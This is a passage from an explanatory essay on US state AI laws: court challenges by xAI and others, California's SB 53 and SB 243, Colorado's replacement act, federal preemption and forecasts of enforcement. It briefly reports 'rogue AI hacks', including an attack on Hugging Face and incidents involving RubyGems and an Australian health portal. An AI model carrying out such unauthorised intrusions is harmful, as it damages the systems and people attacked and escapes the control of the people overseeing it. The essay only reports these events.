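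The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction. California told the Ninth Circuit that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency (Law360, *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*). On 18 November 2026, xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse the judge, and the court had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*).

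Two of the Ninth Circuit's other rulings suggest how it might divide such laws. In 2024 it blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, because those reports would express opinions on controversial subjects. In November 2026 it let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. A company can measure its own emissions, but it has to rely largely on judgment to assess its financial risk from climate change.

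If that is the dividing line, AB 2013 looks fairly safe, because the size and source of a dataset are facts. SB 53 is more open to challenge. Its duty to report incidents is mostly factual, but a safety framework describes how a company assesses catastrophic risk, which is closer to an opinion. SB 53 lets developers choose their own approach and redact trade secrets, which would help the state defend it. If a court still blocked the framework duty, the Midas Project's complaint against OpenAI would lose its basis.

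### Election deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody campaign ad in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. Elon Musk shared it on X. California Governor Gavin Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September he signed two laws that could cover them, and Kohls sued the same day.

One of them, AB 2839, barred people from knowingly spreading materially deceptive content about candidates in the months before an election. It allowed parody only with a label, and let candidates, officials and anyone who had received the content sue. After two weeks, Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". The label had to be at least as large as the biggest text in the video, and a label that size would have filled Kohls's screen. Mendez left in force a narrower rule that audio-only messages must disclose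 the manipulation aloud. In August 2025 he ruled that the law violated the First Amendment.

That month he also struck down AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content. He did so on a different ground, holding that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

Kohls did worse in Minnesota, which has its own law on election deepfakes. In January 2025 a federal judge found that he had no standing to challenge it, because the law covers only videos that a reasonable viewer would think are real, and he had labelled his as parody. Her reading reduced the law's risk to satirists but left it in force against fakes meant to fool voters.

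### How Colorado repealed its law before using it

Colorado's 2024 act lost the support of the people responsible for it long before any court examined it. Governor Jared Polis expressed "reservations" about its effect on innovation when he signed it. Five other leading Colorado Democrats had similar concerns, including Attorney General Phil Weiser, the act's only enforcer, according to News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*. In May 2025, all six asked legislators to delay the act until January 2027, according to xAI's complaint, reproduced by Law360 (2026). Legislators agreed to a shorter delay, from February to June 2026.

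xAI sued in April 2026. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists its arguments: that the act compelled and restricted speech, burdened commerce between states, was too vague, and violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Later that month the Justice Department moved to join the case on the last point. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their systems treat racial groups and the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity.

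The challengers in *xAI v. Weiser* argue that any system will produce some disparities, and that businesses fearing liability will adjust their software by demographic group until the disparities go away, so a law against discrimination would push them to discriminate (Gibson, 2026). The concern is real, but it would apply equally to federal employment law, which has imposed liability for unintentional disparities since 1971 without the Supreme Court striking it down.

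No judge ruled on any of this. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI while the company prepared its request for an injunction, and on 27 April the court granted a joint motion to suspend enforcement. HR Dive (2026) reports that xAI was to file within 28 days of Colorado adopting new rules or new legislation. The legislature passed a replacement, and Polis signed it on 14 May. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suit was still pending in October, although the law covered by the suspension was no longer in place.

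Legislators dropped the duty of care and two other expensive requirements, risk management programmes and impact assessments, which Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* lists among the 2024 act's obligations. They kept a way for people to have wrong data corrected. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) notes that the replacement applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, unlike California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

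This is an amendment rather than drift, but the change is large. Rejected applicants will be able to learn that software played a part, but the new law doesn't punish employers for using a biased tool. Applicants must rely on older discrimination laws to challenge one.

Both sides then turned to Weiser's rules. In August his office asked whether the threshold for counting an output as a "non-de minimis" factor in a decision should be low or high (葉, 2026, *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*). The answer will decide how much ordinary software the law covers. New York City's rules on hiring tools were easy to avoid, which shows how much such choices can matter.

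His office published an interim draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that the draft went beyond the statute and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. Technology and banking groups made similar requests. EPIC, a privacy group, joined the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay in asking for stronger rules, and an EPIC lawyer testified.

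Weiser's office replied to the businesses that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber objected that this promise isn't binding. The Justice Department's charging policy under the CFAA has the same weakness. Weiser can't serve a third consecutive term, so his successor will take office the same month the law takes effect. The statute gives companies firmer protection by requiring the attorney general, until 2030, to allow them 60 days to fix a violation unless it was knowing or repeated.

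### Minnesota's ban on undressing software

Minnesota's law, in force from 1 August 2026, bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users create realistic intimate images of identifiable people from ordinary photographs. Only one legislator voted against it. The law carries civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims can sue for damages, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

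xAI challenged it in late July as an overbroad restriction on speech. The company's position is a little awkward, because it says its own policies already ban such images and it has sued users who get round its filters. Its answer is that the law imposes strict liability, so a single user who defeats the filters could expose the company to a penalty whatever precautions it took. The Justice Department filed a statement that took no side on the injunction but argued that the law went further than federal law, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

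Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its signing to sue. He did not decide whether it was constitutional (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). He wrote that the state had acted "democratically and nearly unanimously" against a harm that xAI did not dispute (Klasfeld 2026, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and its neighbours, blocked the law during xAI's appeal without giving reasons.

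The order may protect only xAI, and only from enforcement by the attorney general. xAI originally asked the trial judge to protect only itself, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not protect people who haven't sued. An order against the attorney general also doesn't normally stop victims from bringing their own suits. The law may therefore still apply to the small apps that exist only to undress people in photos, which are its most obvious target.

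| Law | Time in force before it was stopped | Position at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's AB 2839 on election deepfakes | Two weeks in 2024 | Struck down |
| California's AB 2655 on platforms and election deepfakes | About seven months in 2025 | Struck down |
| Colorado's 2024 act | None | Repealed and replaced |
| Minnesota's ban on undressing software | Two months in 2026 | Blocked during appeal |
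| California's AB 2013 on training data | Not stopped | In force, with an appeal pending |

### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law preempts conflicting state law, as Section 230 preempted AB 2655, but preemption requires a federal law. Congress has passed no general AI statute, and a president can't cancel a state law by executive order.

President Trump's Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, sets out a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws (Proskauer, *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). It told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue over these laws, and told the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful output. The government's intervention in the Colorado case was apparently its first attempt under the order to invalidate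 a state AI law. It relied on the Constitution because it had no AI statute to cite. In July 2026 the administration published a proposal aimed at state AI laws that it considers ideological. The proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had repealed two months earlier (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

Congress could override state AI laws but has repeatedly failed to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans tried again that November, as Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports, but did not succeed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to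 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the largest developers would undergo audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

Proposals to preempt state AI laws then came with stricter federal rules. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, again combined with an override of state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Such a bill would override SB 53 and put developers under a regulator with far more power than that law gives California's attorney general. Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress for a comprehensive framework (Minnesota Attorney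 General's Office, 2026, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI*). Democrats won control of Congress in November, so a bill that overrides state laws without adding federal rules now looks unlikely.

Even if a bill passes, it might change less than its supporters hope. A freeze on state laws about AI development would suspend the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but no state has clearly sued under those laws yet. States have instead sued under consumer protection, privacy and nuisance laws, which would probably survive unless the bill covered them too. Meanwhile, the Justice Department is expanding its own AI enforcement. In November it formed a task force to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

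### Which laws will shrink and which will disappear?

Enforcers can still use a law that a court has narrowed, but not one that has been repealed. An appeals court's narrower reading applies to everyone in its territory. An injunction falls between narrowing and repeal, because the statute remains law and a higher court can make it enforceable again.

Early lawsuits can lead courts to narrow a law. Opponents sued over FOSTA soon after it passed, and the 2023 ruling that upheld it also narrowed it. A state defending its law also has a reason to offer the judge a narrow reading. But a court can narrow a law only where its wording is unclear. Minnesota's ban is fairly precise about what software may not do, so a judge can do little except uphold it or block it.

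Courts and Congress will most likely trim disclosure duties rather than eliminate them. These duties cost little to obey, the leading developers already publish, and courts can separate factual reports from compelled opinions. Rules on what AI systems may do are more likely to be blocked or repealed, because they cost companies more and often restrict what a model may produce, which raises First Amendment questions. Texas's law may survive because it requires proof of a bad purpose, so few respectable companies have reason to challenge it.

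Courts will probably narrow criminal bans slowly, as they did the CFAA, because the people these bans threaten are mostly individuals who don't expect to be charged and couldn't afford to sue first. The first man convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act pleaded guilty, so his case didn't test the law's wording. Bans on political speech are different, because satirists and platforms will challenge them immediately. This pattern rests on a handful of cases, three of them brought by xAI, so it may partly reflect one company's willingness to sue.

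The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) has limited bearing on state AI laws. It told judges to stop accepting a federal agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute and find the best reading themselves. Attorneys general enforce most state AI laws by suing, and courts did not owe them this deference even before the ruling. The ruling also doesn't bind state courts, which decide for themselves how much weight to give Colorado's rules or any that New York's financial regulator writes under the RAISE Act.

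The ruling affects federal agencies more. In 2025 the Supreme Court held that trial judges do not have to follow the Federal Communications Commission's readings of the telephone act. The same principle weakens the administration's plan to preempt state AI laws without Congress. If the FTC declares that its statute overrides a state AI law, a judge can disagree.

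## How far can this history be used to forecast AI enforcement?

An AI law that survives its early lawsuits might be applied to conduct nobody had in mind, as the CFAA was, or go almost unused, like New York City's law on hiring software. Writers have predicted both outcomes. Others expect enforcers to keep relying on older, general laws, or expect attorneys general to enforce the new laws much as legislators intended. Several of these forecasts rely on a few older laws that became well known because something went wrong with them.

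### Spread or disuse

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, treats the CFAA as a warning about writing special laws for new technologies. The act's main provisions changed little after the 1990s, but computers spread from government offices and laboratories to ordinary workplaces and then to phones, so a rule about computer access came to govern everyday office life. Colorado's law on automated decisions could expand in scope the same way if most office software comes to include AI.

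Dickinson also argues that no agency can pursue every violation, so officials choose which ones to pursue, and politics or career ambitions can influence those choices. He quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get". Officials who fear blame may also read rules more broadly than legislators intended. The Food and Drug Administration takes the blame if it approves a harmful drug, but few people notice the patients who suffer while it delays a good one.

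This account fits the prosecution of Lori Drew, but it explains less of the CFAA's history as a whole, because lawsuits by private companies extended the act furthest beyond hacking. Most AI laws do not let private companies sue, so that part of the history is probably a weaker guide to how they will be enforced.

The forecast that the new laws will go unused starts from their text. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) points out that California's frontier AI law holds companies to their own commitments but gives nobody a systematic way to check whether they are keeping them, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit* adds that a single office has to fit AI cases among hundreds of other priorities.

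The first year of SB 53 supports them. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack on Hugging Face fell below the law's reporting threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed, called the choice of the narrower law a mistake. In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of a further violation, claiming that the company had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The suit that California filed two months later did not cite SB 53 in its caption.

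Europe may have a similar problem. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute blames this partly on uncertainty about which incidents companies must report. It wants regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose, which here would mean a broader reading that brings enforcement closer to what legislators wanted.

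Americans for Responsible Innovation was arguing against using SB 53 as a national standard, which gave it a reason to stress the law's weaknesses, but its description of the enforcement mechanisms is accurate. Still, a company may publish a more careful framework because a law requires one, even if nobody ever sues.

### General laws and public enforcers

In June 2026, Benesch's *Where AI Regulation Stands Today Part 2* (2026) identified state attorneys general as the main AI enforcers and older consumer protection, civil rights and privacy statutes as their main tools. Another law firm, Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), also found that attorneys general were acting without waiting for AI legislation. The nine states that sued OpenAI that autumn all relied on general laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta said when he announced California's suit, "Whether it's a car or a toy, the law is simple" (Barmann,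 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

Dickinson gives a theoretical reason to expect this, and to welcome it. Lawyers distinguish rules, which define in advance what is forbidden, from standards, which leave a judge to decide afterwards. Rules are easier to follow but go out of date sooner. SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations is a rule, while California's ban on "unfair" business practices is a standard that courts can apply to any technology.

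His own worry about selective enforcement counts against this solution. The word "unfair" gives an attorney general far more room to choose whom to sue than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does. The Florida Attorney General's Office sought to hold OpenAI's chief executive personally liable under the state's general law on deceptive practices, and also asked the court to end a public nuisance. Drift is also harder to detect under general laws, because their wording is broad enough to cover almost any case.

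Goldberg and Hansen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, focus more on who enforces a law than on what kind of law it is. They argue that government lawyers investigate before they sue and can let a company fix an honest mistake. Bonta reported in 2021 that companies came into compliance after 75 percent of the notices his office sent under California's privacy law. By contrast, private lawyers who earn money from each violation look for small errors that many companies make.

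The history of private lawsuits is useful for forecasting AI enforcement because it shows lawyers moving from one statute to another. In 1995 Congress required investors who sued over false statements to identify the statement and prove a loss. Lawyers then turned to the laws on telephone calls, disability access and credit reports. One woman sued hotels more than 600 times in five years over the accessibility of their websites, though she had no plans to stay in them. In California, lawyers used the state's unfair competition law to sue car dealers for writing "APR" instead of "annual percentage rate". Voters ended most such suits in 2004 with Proposition 64, which limited private claims under that law to people who had lost money or property.

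Goldberg and Hansen are lawyers at a firm that defends companies, and they count only the costs of private suits, though they concede that some attorneys general have brought questionable cases. New York City's hiring law shows the risk of relying on a single government office, which received two complaints in two years.

The line between public and private enforcers is less clear than their argument requires. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states suing OpenAI share counsel. States have sometimes hired private firms for a share of the winnings, as many did against tobacco companies. If these states did so, private lawyers have a profit motive in suits brought by attorneys general. Matthew Platkin, who was New Jersey's attorney general until January 2026, is the first lawyer listed in the suit by Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits against five AI companies. Dickinson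 cites research suggesting that public enforcers also favour large penalties that are easy to publicize.

The four forecasts can all be partly right, because they fit different laws. SB 53 could go unused while lawyers stretch California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, and states keep suing for deception.

### The problem with famous laws

Scholars write about the CFAA and section 1201 largely because enforcement of these laws drifted from what Congress intended. Laws enforced as intended attract fewer articles, so a forecaster who relies on the literature will overestimate how often drift happens.

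Suppose 30 of 80 technology laws drifted, and scholars study half of those but only a tenth of the other 50. They would study 15 laws that drifted and 5 that did not, so 75 percent of the studied laws drifted, compared with 37.5 percent of all 80.

The same calculation works backwards. If a share *p* of the studied laws drifted, and a drifted law is *k* times as likely to attract study as one that did not drift, the true share is

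*p* / (*p* + *k*(1 − *p*)).

With *p* = 0.75 and *k* = 5, this gives 0.75 / (0.75 + 1.25) = 0.375. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either number, and the result is sensitive to them. If drifted laws are only twice as likely to attract study, the true share is 60 percent. If they are ten times as likely, it is about 23 percent.

The bias is probably in the opposite direction for laws that enforcers neglect. A law that produces no cases produces no appeals, and few scholars write about it. If a quarter of studied laws were under-enforced, and such laws were half as likely as others to be studied, the true share of all laws would be 40 percent. The literature would then make scope creep look more common than it is and disuse less common. This matters for forecasting because the frontier laws seem more likely to go unused than to be applied beyond their intended scope.

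CAN-SPAM, the federal spam law of 2003, is one of the less famous cases. Congress passed it almost unanimously (Coyne 2026). It bans deceptive subject lines and requires advertisers to include a physical address and a way to opt out. The Federal Trade Commission is the main enforcer, and people who receive spam cannot sue. Internet providers can sue for a fixed sum per message, but only if the spam "adversely affected" them. In 2009 the Ninth Circuit used that condition to reject a suit by a man who had set up email accounts to collect spam and sue over it. The law has stayed close to its target, though people still receive spam. I chose this one example because it is obscure, so it shows only that obscure laws need not resemble the famous ones.

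Forecasters also disagree about which laws to compare with AI laws. Constangy's *Back to the Future, Part II* uses state privacy laws, while *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) goes back to the Industrial Revolution. Congress first regulated steamboat boilers in 1838, but that law was too weak, and Congress passed a much stricter one in 1852 after boats kept exploding. A forecaster who started with steamboats instead of the CFAA would worry mainly about under-enforcement.

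### What seems to predict drift

Five features stand out in the older technology laws: private suits, criminal penalties, fixed damages, an undefined key term, and liability without proof of harm. The Illinois biometric law and the telephone law have all of these except criminal penalties. The children's privacy law, whose enforcement stayed close to what legislators intended, has only a loosely defined key term and liability without proof of harm.

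However, counting a law's features does not predict its enforcement well. The CFAA and FOSTA, the 2018 law on websites that promote prostitution, both have private suits, criminal penalties and an undefined key term, yet employers used the CFAA constantly and hardly anyone used FOSTA. How easy a claim is to prove and whether anyone has a reason to bring it probably matter more than the number of features. The list also comes from the same few laws it is supposed to explain, so the AI laws will be its first real test.

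| Law | Private suits | Criminal penalties | Fixed damages | Undefined key term | Liability without harm | Likelier direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Whistleblowers only | No | No | Mostly defined, though "materially misleading" is loose | Yes, for publishing duties and false statements | Disuse |
| New York RAISE Act | No | No | No | Mostly defined | Yes, for the same duties | Disuse, unless the new office is active |
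| Colorado SB 26-189 | No | No | No | "Materially influence", until the rules are final | Yes | Disuse at first |
| California SB 243 | Yes | No | $1,000 per violation | "Companion chatbot" is broad and "violation" has no counting rule | No | Scope creep |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, crime | No | Yes | No | Few | Not for images of adults, which require harm or intent to harm | On target |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal duty | No | No | No | "Good faith" is loose | Yes | Scope creep outside court |
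| EU AI Act | No | No | No | Several, such as "significant harm" | Yes, for most duties | Disuse at first, varying by country |

SB 243 is the only one of these laws that lets private plaintiffs sue for a fixed sum. Its main safeguard is that they must show an "injury in fact", a phrase from federal law on who may sue. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a "bare procedural violation" does not count as such an injury. State courts don't have to follow that case, but a chatbot company will argue that legislators chose the phrase to adopt its rule. Proposition 64 required private plaintiffs under the unfair competition law to show both an injury in fact and a loss of money or property, while SB 243 requires only the injury. A teenager who lost sleep but no money might therefore succeed under SB 243 but not under the unfair competition law.

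An early forecast on JD Supra was that private suits under AI statutes would be limited in scope and "uniquely unsuited for class litigation". Injuries such as distress vary from user to user, which makes a class action difficult, but a missed break reminder is much the same for everyone. The forecast therefore depends on whether judges accept such a shared failure as an injury.

Scope creep under the TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty would show up mainly in the platforms' own records of requests.

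### How long corrections take

Courts and legislatures eventually cut back all four of the older laws that spread. The time this took depends on where the clock starts.

| Law | Wording adopted | First sign of spread | Correction | Years from wording | Years from first sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | 1986 | 2000, the self-storage ruling | 2021, Supreme Court | 35 | 21 |
| Telephone law | 1991 | 2003, the agency's wider definition | 2021, Supreme Court | 30 | 18 |
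| Section 1201 | 1998 | 2002, the toner suit | 2004, two appeals courts | 6 | 2 |
| Illinois biometric law | 2008 | 2017, the first rush of suits | 2024, legislature | 16 | 7 |

Correction came on average about 22 years after the wording was adopted and 12 years after the first sign of spread. The second figure better indicates how long people live with a stretched law. If SB 243 began to spread in 2027, a delay of 12 years would put its correction in 2039, and the range in the table would put it between 2029 and 2048.

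Four cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the dates involve judgement. On a strict view, section 1201 has gone 28 years without a full correction, since the Ninth Circuit rejected part of the correction in 2010 and the Supreme Court has not settled the question. The table also leaves out laws that spread and that nobody has yet cut back, which makes the average time to correction look too short.

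State legislatures may correct laws faster than the Supreme Court does. Illinois changed its law a year after its highest court asked for clarity. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI act after two years, though before any enforcement and under heavy pressure from businesses. Corrections that strengthen enforcement have a weaker lobby, because the people who would benefit are usually scattered. SB 53 is an odd exception, since OpenAI asked for a stricter version eight months after the law took effect.

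### Where the comparison fails

Almost anyone with a computer could violate the CFAA, while SB 53's penalty applies to a handful of companies. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded that legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and left out models below the computing threshold. An attorney general cannot extend the law to a salesman or a schoolteacher. These companies can afford to fight in court and can lobby for changes when a case goes against them. With so few possible defendants, there will be few rulings, so a single case could settle what the law means for years. SB 243, Colorado's act and the TAKE IT DOWN Act cover far more businesses or people, so this difference does not apply to them.

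Another difference is that the CFAA and section 1201 prohibit certain acts, while SB 53 and the other frontier laws mostly require companies to publish and report. A disclosure law can fail if companies publish documents with little useful information. *Boiler Wrecks* records this worry about SB 1047, that developers who assess and report their own risks may do so superficially.

The use of disclosure laws can also spread, however. The investor suits that Congress restricted in 1995 concerned companies' public statements, and they were numerous because private lawyers could bring them for large classes of shareholders. The frontier AI laws do not provide for such private suits, which is a better reason to expect few of them than the laws' focus on disclosure.

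Technical change is also faster now. Computers took about two decades after 1986 to reach nearly every worker, so the CFAA's reach grew slowly. The California privacy act of 2020 required a state agency to write rules on automated decisions. Constangy reports that this took so long that events overtook much of the act's original scope. Legislators writing AI laws face the same problem and have less time to deal with it.

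Technological change can also narrow a law's reach. The telephone law came to cover fewer calls as companies stopped dialling numbers at random. SB 53 could likewise cover fewer dangerous models if developers learn to train them with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Boiler Wrecks* notes that an early version of SB 1047 covered models that performed as well as those above the threshold, and that legislators dropped this clause under political pressure in 2024. Cheaper computing would have the opposite effect by bringing more models above the threshold, though the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the penalty.

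### Expectations with dates

The forecasts below are inferences from the record as of early December 2026. None of the writers named above made them, and the percentages are rough judgements.

| Expectation | By the end of | Rough probability |
|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general will have brought no more than two suits that seek SB 53's own penalty | 2027 | 85% |
| Neither New York nor Illinois will have sued under its frontier law | 2027 | 85% |
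| Most new state suits against AI developers will rely mainly on consumer protection, privacy or nuisance law | 2027 | 90% |
| California will have changed SB 53 so that companies must report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face | 2027 | 60% |
| The European Commission will not have fined a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act | 2027 | 80% |
| Someone will have sued under SB 243 over a product that is neither a companion app nor a general-purpose assistant, such as a game or a language tutor | 2028 | 65% |
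| Colorado's attorney general will have brought fewer than five suits under the new act | 2028 | 85% |

The European figure reflects how slowly the Commission has moved before. It took about two years from opening its case against X to imposing its first fine under the Digital Services Act. Colorado's figure reflects the fact that, until 2030, companies will get 60 days to fix most violations.

Three or more suits seeking SB 53's penalty would be strong evidence against the forecast that it will go unused. The list of predictors would look weaker if no suit under SB 243 reached beyond companion apps and general assistants by the end of 2028, because SB 243 fits that list more clearly than any other AI law. The forecast that SB 53 will be amended is the least certain of the seven. OpenAI's support makes an amendment easier, but legislators would have to agree on a definition that covers serious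 break-ins without flooding the state with reports of minor ones.

A federal law could upset several of these expectations at once. Barmann notes that a comprehensive AI bill, supported by OpenAI and Anthropic, is still before Congress. If Congress passed it in 2027 and overrode the state frontier laws, California, New York and Illinois would bring few or no suits under them, but that would not show that the states had neglected enforcement.
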